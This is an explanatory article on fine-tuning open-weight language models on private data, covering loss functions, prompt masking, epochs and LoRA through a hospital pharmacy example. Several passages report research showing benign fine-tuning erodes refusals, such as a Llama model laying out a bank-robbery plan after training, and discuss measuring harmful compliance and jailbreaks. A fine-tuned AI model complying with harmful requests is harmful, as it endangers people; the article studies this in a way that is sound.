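# Fine-tuning open-weight language models on private data: how it works and what it changes

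## What does a developer do when it fine-tunes an open-weight model on private data?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and train further. A hospital or a law publisher can therefore adapt a capable model to records it would never put on the internet, instead of building one from scratch. Open-weight models have become ordinary business tools within about a year. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that their share of traffic through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that routes requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

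The provider is the organisation that trains a model and releases its weights. The developer is the organisation that downloads the model and fine-tunes it, and the users are the people who ask the fine-tuned model questions.

### What the developer downloads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters (also called weights), which are numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use. According to Gillin, open-weight models range from under a billion parameters to nearly three trillion. Downloading an open-weight model essentially means downloading a very large file of these numbers. The training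 data and code may not be included, and licences differ in the commercial uses they permit.

Providers train a model in two broad stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in text that runs to trillions of tokens. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a passage, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during this stage. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if it were completing a worksheet.

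Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The provider trains it on sample conversations, on pairs of answers ranked by a person or another model, and on tasks with a reward for success. The model also learns its chat template, the fixed marker tokens that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and acquires most of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

A fine-tuned model's refusals come mostly from the post-training done before the developer got the model, not from the trillions of tokens of pretraining that preceded it. When people speak loosely of the safety a fine-tuned model "inherits from the pretrained model", "pretrained" only means "already trained when the developer got it". In *Thomson*, the technical report on a model that Thomson Reuters built from open weights, Chen, Parker and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that providers instil a model's values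 mainly in post-training, so a developer can change them fairly cheaply. Their own result is consistent with this. A direct edit to the weights and a round of training on preferred answers raised their models' scores on a test of politically contested topics by roughly 75 points out of 100, while general capability changed by no more than a point. That experiment concerned political slant, so it supports the claim about refusals only indirectly.

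Pretraining contributes to safety by leaving a model ignorant of some subjects. Casper and colleagues judge from recent work that filtering whole scientific domains out of the pretraining data can build durable safeguards into a model. Filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, has not had that effect.

### One project from start to finish

In a typical case, a hospital group might have 4,000 questions that ward staff sent to its pharmacists over the years, each with the pharmacist's answer, and want a model that answers new questions the way the pharmacists did.

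The hospital first has to choose a model. Size determines what hardware it needs and the licence determines whether it may use the model at all, but the useful test is to run several candidates on its own questions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this at a larger scale and picked the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 after trying candidates on coding knowledge and on its own code (Lorica, 2026, *What I learned from companies training their own models*). The hospital will almost certainly choose a version that has already been through post-training, because it wants a model that can hold a conversation, so the model it downloads will usually already refuse some requests.

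Then comes the data, which takes longer than anyone expects. Someone has to strip out patients' names, delete duplicates and throw away advice that has gone out of date. A script puts each question into the user's turn of the chat template and each answer into the assistant's turn. The hospital also sets aside, say, 400 pairs that the model will never train on, and checks that no near-copies of them remain in the other 3,600. (For Thomson, Chen and colleagues checked the training documents against their test material for shared runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens.)

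Expert answers can be difficult to train on because experts disagree. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, cites a legal benchmark on which three specialists scored the same answers out of ten. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kardos-Nyheim warns that if a developer trains on such material without resolving the disagreements, the model learns an average of several incompatible standards. Two pharmacists with different habits about dosage warnings would cause the same problem.

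Training is the short part of the work. A program feeds the pairs to the model in small batches, computes a loss (a number that is high when the model gave the pharmacists' answers a low probability) and shifts the parameters slightly to lower it. Each shift is called a step. With batches of eight, one pass through 3,600 pairs takes 450 steps. Experiments on fine-tuning often use even less training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained most of their models for 200 steps on 1,600 examples, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

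The hospital can do this on its own machines or on rented ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker, a rental service that the developer's program controls with only four commands: generate text from the model, compute how each parameter should change, make the change, and save the state of the training. Tinker offers models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters.

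Next the hospital tests the fine-tuned model on the 400 held-out pairs and compares it with the downloaded model. Gains can be large. Thinking Machines Lab reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts) raised a small Qwen model's score from 42.9% to 63.2% on a test of tool use, in which a model has to call other software correctly. If the hospital tries ten training runs and keeps the best, it needs a second untouched set for the final score, because the best run may have scored highest on the first set partly by luck. Chen and colleagues used one group of evaluations to guide training and another to report results, although both groups included questions from some of the same public benchmarks. A test on pharmacy questions measures only performance on those questions, so it will not show what else the training changed.

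Last, the hospital deploys the model, which means connecting it to a product that people use. For example, CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, is a product that uses several models, including one called Thomson. CoCounsel first used Thomson to extract answers to up to 100 questions from up to 10,000 documents, as Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson* explains. Lorica reports that the company's chief technology officer estimates Thomson handles 5 to 10% of CoCounsel's model use.

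### Why not just give the model the documents?

A developer can use private knowledge more cheaply without changing the model's parameters. It can write instructions and a few examples into the prompt, or it can use retrieval, in which software searches the private documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. Retrieval also works better than fine-tuning for facts that change, because the developer only has to replace a document.

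C3 AI, a business software company, found retrieval insufficient for its own programming framework, which does not appear in public training data. Lorica reports that retrieval alone gave an 11% pass rate on the company's internal coding test. Agents and tools brought leading commercial models to around 60%, but a response then took about two minutes. These figures are decent evidence that retrieval was a poor substitute for training on the framework, but they do not by themselves show how much training added.

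In its launch announcement, Thomson Reuters (2026) claims that training on its own content, with human expertise, "produces gains that content access alone does not". Some of the company's evidence cannot establish this. Kardos-Nyheim reports that in a legal research test, the cited sources supported 83% of the claims made by the company's model, Thomson, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading commercial models. But Thomson searched the company's legal databases while the other two searched the open web, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of better sources.

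In the technical report, Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same tools to Thomson and the Qwen model it came from. On a benchmark of legal tasks for AI agents, Thomson scored 85.7% and the Qwen model 70.6%. On long legal research reports, Thomson scored 88.9% and the Qwen model 87.3%. So training improved the model beyond what access to content provided, by a lot on the agent tasks but very little on the research reports.

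Thomson Reuters says it fine-tuned a model not only for accuracy but also to control how the model behaves, what it costs to run, where it runs and how the company protects its clients' data. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company might care only about the last two. Private data can also be a company's own material rather than its customers' data. Thomson Reuters trained on its own archive, and *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) states that the company never trains the model on customer data.

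Thomson is an extreme case, and it differs from the hospital's project in more than scale. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run at under $450,000 and of the whole development at about $40 million. They continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, then used preference training and reinforcement learning. They left out a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning, the method the hospital is using, because in their experience it makes a model forget quickly. The company had started with more modest LoRA experiments, which Lorica reports improved the models on the targeted tasks but made them worse at others.

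### Who can see what

The provider knows what it trained the model on and how it tested the result, but after release it knows little about how people use the model. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model or reliably recall the copies already in circulation. Their example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot tell what most of those people did with it.

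The developer can inspect every parameter, its own data and its own test results, but usually not the provider's training data. Users see only the answers, and generally cannot tell which model produced them, what the developer trained it on, or whether anyone tested it afterwards. If the developer rents a training service, the examples pass through that service's machines and the service stores the saved models. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own their content and that the company never trains on it, but this protection is contractual rather than technical.

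Because of this division, the provider's published safety tests apply to the model the developer downloaded, not the fine-tuned model that users talk to. In an example from Cao and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused when asked how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, it began to lay out a plan. It still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems.

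The Thomson project shows the same gap at the other end of the scale. Chen and colleagues ran the same 11,167 safety cases on three successive models: the original Qwen, an intermediate model called Snowdon whose political values they had changed, and the finished Thomson. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the models passed 95.9%, 78.8% and 93.4% of the cases, respectively. Testing Qwen alone could not have revealed the 17-point drop in Snowdon. However, Snowdon was made with a weight edit and preference training, not supervised fine-tuning, and the team marked the answers with an automated grader that nobody had checked against human judgement.

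### The harmful compliance rate

Most research on this problem relies on the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when no one is attacking the model. To compute it, a researcher collects harmful requests, records the model's answer to each, and has a judge (a person, a keyword search or another language model) mark each answer 1 for compliance or 0 for anything else. The rate is the average of these marks.

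Cao and colleagues used 288 harmful requests from two public collections and cut each answer off at 128 tokens. A language model then sorted the answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative without the help requested), compliance and incoherent text. The score is the percentage of answers that complied. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as downloaded, complied with two requests (0.7%). For the LoRA-trained models, a second judge from a different model family agreed with the first on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases, so the choice between those two judges hardly matters in this study.

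The choice of grader can matter a lot across studies, and so can the choice of requests. Under a single grader, Snowdon passed 93% of the cases about resisting manipulated instructions and 75% of those about harmful content. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely compare such rates when they should not. They say the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They give the example of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A similar mismatch occurs when one team draws a single answer to each request while another draws fifty and keeps the worst. Their paper is about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, but the warning also applies to fine-tuned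 models because the arithmetic is the same.

Using the same judge before and after training removes much, but not all, of the problem of comparing refusals. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) avoids keyword matching because that method undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's learned style. Under keyword matching, a model that had learned to refuse in new words would appear to have stopped refusing.

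Chat models also differ in how often they comply with these requests before any fine-tuning, from 0.7% to 24.3% among the eight that Cao and colleagues tested. Complying with a quarter of the requests after fine-tuning would therefore be almost no change for Ministral-8B but a large increase for Llama.

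## What does the fine-tuning loss reward, and how does a training step lower it?

In supervised fine-tuning, the training program gives the model a prompt and the recorded answer up to some point, then takes the probability that the model assigns to the next token in that answer. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. The loss is 0 at a probability of 1, 0.693 at 0.50, 1.609 at 0.20 and 4.605 at 0.01.

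During this process, the model generates no text and predicts each token from the pharmacist's preceding words, even where it gave a different word a higher probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Lowering the loss therefore makes the recorded answers more probable word for word. If the pharmacist wrote "Take it with food" but the model gives "Take it after a meal" a much higher probability, the loss is high at "with", although a patient would do much the same thing either way.

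Masking means leaving some tokens out of the loss. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeBlock*, write the masked loss with a number m for every token, equal to 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not:

L = − (Σ mₜ log pₜ) / (Σ mₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t, and the sums run over all the tokens in the training data (in practice, over one batch at a time). This is the cross-entropy loss. The model still uses masked tokens, such as those in the ward's question, as context for predicting the answer, but the loss leaves out its predictions of the masked tokens themselves. Because the loss averages over tokens, one answer of 400 tokens weighs as much as forty answers of ten tokens each.

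### What the loss has to do with KL divergence

The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take one prompt, and let q be the distribution of recorded answers to it and p the model's distribution. The divergence from the data to the model is the sum of q log(q/p) over all possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives

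KL(q‖p) = Σ q log q − Σ q log p

The last term, with its minus sign, is the model's average loss on whole answers. The term before it is the negative of the data's entropy, which measures how much the recorded answers vary. So the average loss equals the KL divergence plus the data's entropy. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation and averages it over the prompts in the dataset. Training cannot change the data's entropy, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the model's answers closer to the recorded ones.

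Suppose the hospital's data contain the same question ten times, with seven pharmacists giving answer A and three giving answer B. The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. That minimum is 0.611, the entropy of the answers. The fine-tuned model will contradict itself about as often as the pharmacists contradicted each other, which is one way to understand Kardos-Nyheim's warning about training on experts who disagree.

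However, most questions in a private dataset appear only once. For these questions, the recorded distribution puts all its probability on one answer, so its entropy and the lowest possible loss are both zero. A model that reached zero loss on them would reproduce the recorded answers word for word.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded token. If that probability is 0.20, the loss is 1.609 whether the other 0.80 goes to a harmless synonym or to ten times the correct dose. The loss is also averaged only over the prompts in the developer's dataset, so it sets no target for the model's answer to any other prompt.

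*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) measures this second point by comparing a model's actual loss with the entropy of its own predictions, which is the loss it would have on average if its probabilities were right. In theory, the two should be equal on the training data once training has converged. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, loss and entropy matched on the pretraining data before fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, they matched on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data. Entropy fell on both datasets, meaning the models had become more certain of their predictions, but nothing in the fine-tuning loss kept that certainty accurate on the pretraining data.

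### One step, worked through

A model does not produce probabilities directly. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Putting this into the loss gives log Σ exp(zⱼ) minus the logit of the recorded token. The derivative of the first part with respect to logit i is exactly pᵢ. The second part contributes −1 for the recorded token and nothing for the others. The gradient at the logits is therefore the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for every other token. (*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the loss with this same "one-hot" target.)

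Suppose a retailer is fine-tuning a model on replies from its support desk, and one recorded reply begins with "Your", as in "Your parcel left the warehouse on Monday". To keep the arithmetic short, this example allows only three first words. The model gives "Your" a probability of 0.20, "I" 0.70 and "The" 0.10, so the loss on the first word is 1.609. A step of size one subtracts the gradient from the logits.

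| Opening | Probability before | Target | Gradient | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your" | 0.20 | 1 | −0.80 | +0.80 | 0.504 |
| "I" | 0.70 | 0 | +0.70 | −0.70 | 0.394 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.102 |

The loss falls to 0.685. Almost all the probability that "Your" gained came from "I", previously the most likely opening. The probability of "The" rose slightly although its logit fell, because the logit of "I" fell much further. A second step of the same size would raise the probability of "Your" to about 0.698 and lower the loss to about 0.359.

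The second step achieves less because the push on the recorded token is 1 minus its probability. The push is 0.99 when the token's probability is 0.01, but only 0.01 when its probability is 0.99. Fine-tuning therefore pushes most on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and very little on those it already predicts well. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) notes that the large updates from unlikely tokens can be disruptive.

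### Why the step moves answers to other prompts

Training changes the logits only by changing the weights that produce them. The program works backwards through the network, a procedure called backpropagation, to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each trainable weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. It averages these derivatives over the batch and moves each trainable weight a small distance, controlled by the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss.

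The default learning rate in TRL, a widely used training library, is 0.00002, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *SFT Trainer*. The page recommends a higher rate, around 0.0001, when the developer trains only added parameters, as with LoRA. An experiment at Baseten, a company that hosts and trains models, suggests an even higher rate for LoRA. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tried a range of rates on nine models and four customers' datasets. The best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the best for full fine-tuning was near 0.00003. At 0.003, some LoRA runs became unstable and finished with a higher loss than they had reached earlier.

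These steps look tiny, but the same weights serve every prompt. When a step makes "Your" likelier after a question about a parcel, it also changes the model's answers to questions about medicines, poems and explosives. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, uses a formula for the size of this side effect. For a small step on prompt x, the log-probabilities on another prompt x′ change by approximately

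−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

G is the gradient at the logits from the worked example, which is the predicted probability minus the target. η is the learning rate. K measures how much the logits on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. If K were zero for a pair of prompts, training on one would not change the model's predictions on the other, but nothing in the loss makes K zero for the prompts where the developer wants the model's behavior to stay the same.

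Suppose the model, given a harmful request, assigns a probability of 0.90 to "I" as the first token and 0.05 each to "Your" and "The". Suppose also that 30% of each logit change from the parcel reply carries over to this request. A single training step on that reply then lowers the probability of "I" from 0.90 to 0.867. Many refusals open with "I", as in "I can't help with that". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work which found that the first token largely determines whether an answer is safe, because each later token depends on it.

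This only illustrates how training on a harmless example could affect refusals. It does not establish that real models refuse less because they become less likely to open with "I". Many helpful answers also open with "I", and training on support desk replies that begin "I have checked your order" would raise the probability of that first token without making the model more likely to refuse.

### Which tokens count

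Developers usually want the model to learn the answers and not the questions, so they mask the prompt. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes masking all prompt tokens during supervised fine-tuning of the company's model for businesses, including instructions, tool descriptions and earlier turns of the conversation.

A developer who relies on default settings may not get this. TRL accepts the same examples in more than one format, and the format determines what goes into the loss. If each example has separate "prompt" and "completion" fields, TRL computes the loss on the completion only. If each example is a single list of messages, TRL computes it on the whole conversation, including the user's turns, unless the developer turns on `assistant_only_loss`, which is off by default. The hospital could save its 3,600 pairs in either format, and the two training runs would look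 similar but optimise different things.

The setting also needs a chat template that marks where the assistant's text begins and ends. Hugging Face says the library adds these marks automatically for known model families, such as Qwen3, and advises users of other models to check their templates. By default, the library also cuts each example to its first 1,024 tokens, so if the prompt includes a long patient history, part or all of the pharmacist's answer can be left out of training.

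How much masking the prompts matters depends on how long they are relative to the answers. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) compared two versions of the Alpaca instruction data, one with long answers and one with short ones. In the long-answer version, prompts averaged about 21 tokens and answers 163, so prompts would supply only 11% of the tokens in an unmasked loss. In the short-answer version, prompts averaged 179 tokens and answers 15, so prompts would supply more than 90%.

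One experiment tested ten weights for the prompt tokens, from 0 (masked) to 1 (counted in full), on two Llama models and three datasets, and scored all 60 fine-tuned models on 13 benchmarks. For models trained on short answers, the weight had a statistically significant effect, and the fitted curve peaked at a weight of about 0.24. That peak is an average across benchmarks, and the best weight varied between them. Several multiple-choice and short-answer tests had their highest scores at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, while tests of long written answers had theirs at a weight near 1, around 20 percentage points above the worst setting.

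For long answers, the study found no significant effect and concluded that developers can ignore the weight. But the statistical model did not fit the long-answer data properly, which weakens that conclusion. The study also used only one random seed per setting, and it created the short-answer data artificially by reversing examples so that the language model had to predict the question from the answer.

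Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, reached a similar view by comparing training that masks the prompts with training that counts them fully in the loss. Counting the prompts helped most when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. On one such dataset of 13,533 examples, it raised a Llama-2 model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 4.4% to 9.8%. Gains like this are behind the paper's headline improvement of over 100%, but this one started from a very low base. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the win rate did not improve (33.1% masked, 32.9% unmasked), though the average over 18 other tasks rose from 48.8 to 49.6.

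Shi and colleagues' explanation is that a loss on the prompts keeps the model from fitting the answers too closely. After training on LIMA, the model with masked prompts had a lower loss on the training answers than the model with a loss on the prompts (1.37 against 1.45), but a higher loss on answers from a different dataset (1.32 against 1.17). They present their method as something to try when data are scarce, not as a replacement for the usual one.

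Later work has not settled how much weight the loss should give to prompt tokens. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights of both prompt and answer tokens and trained 525 models. The standard setting, which masks prompts and gives answers full weight, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Giving both prompts and answers full weight had the best score in one. The best weights beat the standard setting by 6.55% on average.

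These numbers make masking look worse than it is. Each combination had 35 settings, so if all were equally good, any one setting would be best in about 0.4 of the 15 combinations on average, and zero wins or one win would be unremarkable. The average gain is also inflated, because the researchers picked the best of the 35 settings after seeing the scores. A finer count in the same paper even favours masking. Across 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, a non-zero prompt weight was best in 43 and a prompt weight of zero in the other 32. Only 5 of the 35 settings have a prompt weight of zero, so by chance they would have been best in about 11.

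In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without prompt masking on a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 30,000 school mathematics problems. Masking the prompts lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7, and from 31.8 to 29.7 with English and French left out. They suggest that predicting the questions helps a model learn a language it has seen little of. That is plausible, but the masked model did better in four of the seven languages, and each language had only 250 test questions.

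Masking can also exclude parts of the answer from the loss. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code and computed the loss on only about 6.9% of the answer tokens, chosen as complete pieces of code such as an assignment or a condition. The models matched or beat ones trained on every token. Training on complete pieces also gave a score 11.7 points higher than training on the same number of isolated tokens with a high loss.

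Masking the prompts is still the sensible place for the hospital to start, because the questions from its wards contain patients' details. Including prompts in the loss trains the model to produce those details, and a model that has been tampered with can then leak them. Masking may give up some benefit, since including prompts can help when questions are long and replies are brief, as they are in the hospital's data.

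### Several passes over the same data

One pass through the training data is an epoch, and TRL makes three by default. The training loss usually keeps falling as the model sees the same answers again. The loss on the held-out pairs also falls at first, because the model is learning general features of pharmacists' answers, but it may later start to rise. From that point the model is overfitting, which means it is learning details specific to the training examples and giving unseen answers a lower probability than before.

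*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which fine-tunes models to write code, reports a typical curve in which the held-out loss on one benchmark fell from 0.409 after the first epoch to 0.389 after the second, then rose to 0.444 after the third and 0.501 after the fifth. A developer who used TRL's default number of epochs would have trained past the minimum. The paper also tested saved models on the programming tasks, and on both benchmarks the model from the third epoch was the worst of the three tested. The held-out set had only 16 problems, but repeating the procedure with 49 led to the same choice of epoch.

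O'Neill and colleagues found much the same on their customers' data. The held-out loss began to rise after about two epochs, the quality of the answers stopped improving, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss but did not make a third pass worthwhile. Unlike a hospital's old emails, though, the training answers were unusually clean, because a model had rewritten each one until it passed the customer's own evaluation.

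Held-out loss is useful for comparing runs that are otherwise alike. When O'Neill and colleagues compared runs with the same model, dataset and method, a lower loss generally went with better answers. The rank correlations were between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with better answers. This relationship did not hold across model families. The dataset accounted for 56–87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size accounted for almost none, so a developer cannot compare losses across datasets or judge a loss of 0.4 on its own.

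Training on long step-by-step reasoning is an exception to this pattern. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Olmo3-7B trained on the same data for up to 32 epochs. Its training loss approached zero and its held-out loss rose substantially, yet its accuracy on reasoning tests kept improving. Part of the reason may be that the model finished only 24% of its answers after one epoch, but 89% after 32. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) shows a milder version of the effect, with accuracy in mathematics and coding rising until the fifth or sixth epoch. It suggests that some overfitting helps because a model writing a long answer has to continue from its own words, while in training it always continued from the recorded ones.

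The loss can rise without accuracy falling. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), which studies pretraining, explains why this happens on multiple-choice tests. The loss depends on the absolute probability of the right answer, while accuracy depends only on whether that answer is more probable than the wrong ones. Suppose the right answer falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while its closest rival falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The loss rises from 1.204 to 1.609, but the model still picks the right answer, and its lead over that rival grows from 0.05 to 0.15.

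So the hospital should save the model after each epoch and test each version on real pharmacy questions, using the held-out loss to narrow the choice. For short factual replies, two epochs is a better first guess than three.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

If the largest pushes come from the tokens the model found least likely, one remedy is to shrink them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose multiplying the loss on each token by the model's own probability for that token. They call this Dynamic Fine-Tuning, and TRL offers it as an option:

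L = − Σ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", tells the program to treat the multiplier as a fixed number when it computes the derivatives.

Their argument starts from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. They show that the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning has the same form, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the recorded answer exactly and 0 for anything else. This reward is multiplied by 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer. The factor 1/p grows very large when the recorded answer is improbable, and multiplying the gradient by p cancels it.

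In the parcel example, the gradient shrinks to a fifth of its size because "Your" had a probability of 0.20. One step then raises that probability to 0.249 instead of 0.504. The push on a recorded token with probability p becomes p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.50 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.0099, a hundredth of its push under the ordinary loss.

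Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged each model's accuracy over five tests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 18.0%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which uses a new loss, raised it to 31.6%. On olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the same model's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.1%. The advantage was far smaller for Llama-3.2-3B, which gained 3.5 points with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 2.1 with ordinary fine-tuning.

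Those results probably overstate how well the method would work on private data. The Qwen model had already had extensive training in mathematics, so an answer to which it gave a very low probability may often have been just an odd way of writing something it could already do. A hospital's data contain names of local protocols and in-house abbreviations that were not in the downloaded model's training data. Their probabilities start near zero, so Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives these tokens almost no weight. If seven pharmacists said A and three said B, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushes the model towards answering A every time. Some developers would prefer that, but the minority answer is lost even if it was right.

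### What the loss leaves out

The loss depends only on the recorded tokens, their probabilities and the mask. If the hospital's 3,600 pairs include no harmful requests, a fine-tuned model that refuses every harmful request can have exactly the same loss as one that refuses none. Testing on the held-out pairs would not reveal the difference either, because they come from the same collection. Fine-tuning affects refusals only as a by-product of changing shared weights, so the effect can vary with the training data. Cao and colleagues found that Llama still refused the bank-robbery question after training on mathematics, but not after the same number of steps on everyday instructions.

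The loss has no term for the model's other skills either, but a developer can add one. Cohere sometimes mixes in pretraining data or penalises movement away from the original weights. Shi and colleagues tried penalising the KL divergence from the original model while training Llama-2 on 9,229 examples. The average score on 18 general tasks fell from 49.3 to 45.5 without the penalty and stayed at 49.3 with it. But the model's win rate on a test of open-ended answers, which was 0.01% before fine-tuning, rose to 2.28% without the penalty and only 0.04% with it. At that strength, the penalty protected the old skills by preventing the model from learning the new one. Other methods add a term specifically for safety.

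Lowering the loss can work against secrecy. If someone forgets to remove a patient's name from an answer, the name counts like any other token, and the loss falls as the model gets better at producing it. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested their short-answer models on 10,000 prompts from the training data. The models trained with prompts masked or given a small weight in the loss had memorised most of the answers, and their output scored close to 80 out of 100 for overlap with the recorded text.

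## How far does training move a model, and what does the model forget?

Training changes weights that the model also uses to respond to prompts unlike anything in the developer's data, so it matters how far those weights move. Full fine-tuning may change every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small correction to some of them.

### What LoRA adds to a weight matrix

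Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another as the model processes text. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a scaling constant that the developer chooses. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 of its weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in each of B and A, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original count. At rank 256, the share is 12.5%.

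Matrix A compresses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 16, and matrix B maps those 16 to 4,096 outputs. The correction can therefore depend on only 16 independent combinations of the inputs, while a full update can depend on as many as 4,096. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and training begins from the downloaded model unchanged.

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than LoRA because the program has to store a gradient and running averages for every weight. LoRA also needs less arithmetic. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts 3N² multiplications per token for full fine-tuning of an N by N matrix and 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA, or 67% as many in the example above. However, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning in standard software at the same batch size.

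The trained A and B matrices form an adapter, which the developer can store separately from the model. One server can hold a single copy of the model and many adapters, so a hospital group could keep one adapter for pharmacy and another for radiology.

### Learning rate, steps and rank

Fine-tuning programs usually use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the derivatives so that each step moves each trainable weight by roughly the learning rate. Two passes over the hospital's 3,600 pairs take 900 steps. At a constant learning rate of 0.00002, a weight moves about 0.018 if every step pushes it in the same direction. If the pushes are randomly up or down, they mostly cancel, and the weight ends up only about 0.0006 from where it started. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore limit how far the model can move, and the consistency of the data determines how close it gets to that limit.

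With LoRA, the change in W is the product of two matrices, A and B, so its size depends on both. While B is still close to zero, changes to A have almost no effect, so the same learning rate moves the model less at the start of the run than later. Thinking Machines tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested a factor of 15. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found a factor of ten on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nobody has a good theoretical explanation for this factor. O'Neill and colleagues' best rates on customer data differed by a factor of about 33, so ten is a starting point for a search.

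Rank has little effect on the early steps. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected first change in W is the same at rank 1 as at rank 256. Rank matters later in training, when a small adapter runs out of capacity to fit the data.

### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

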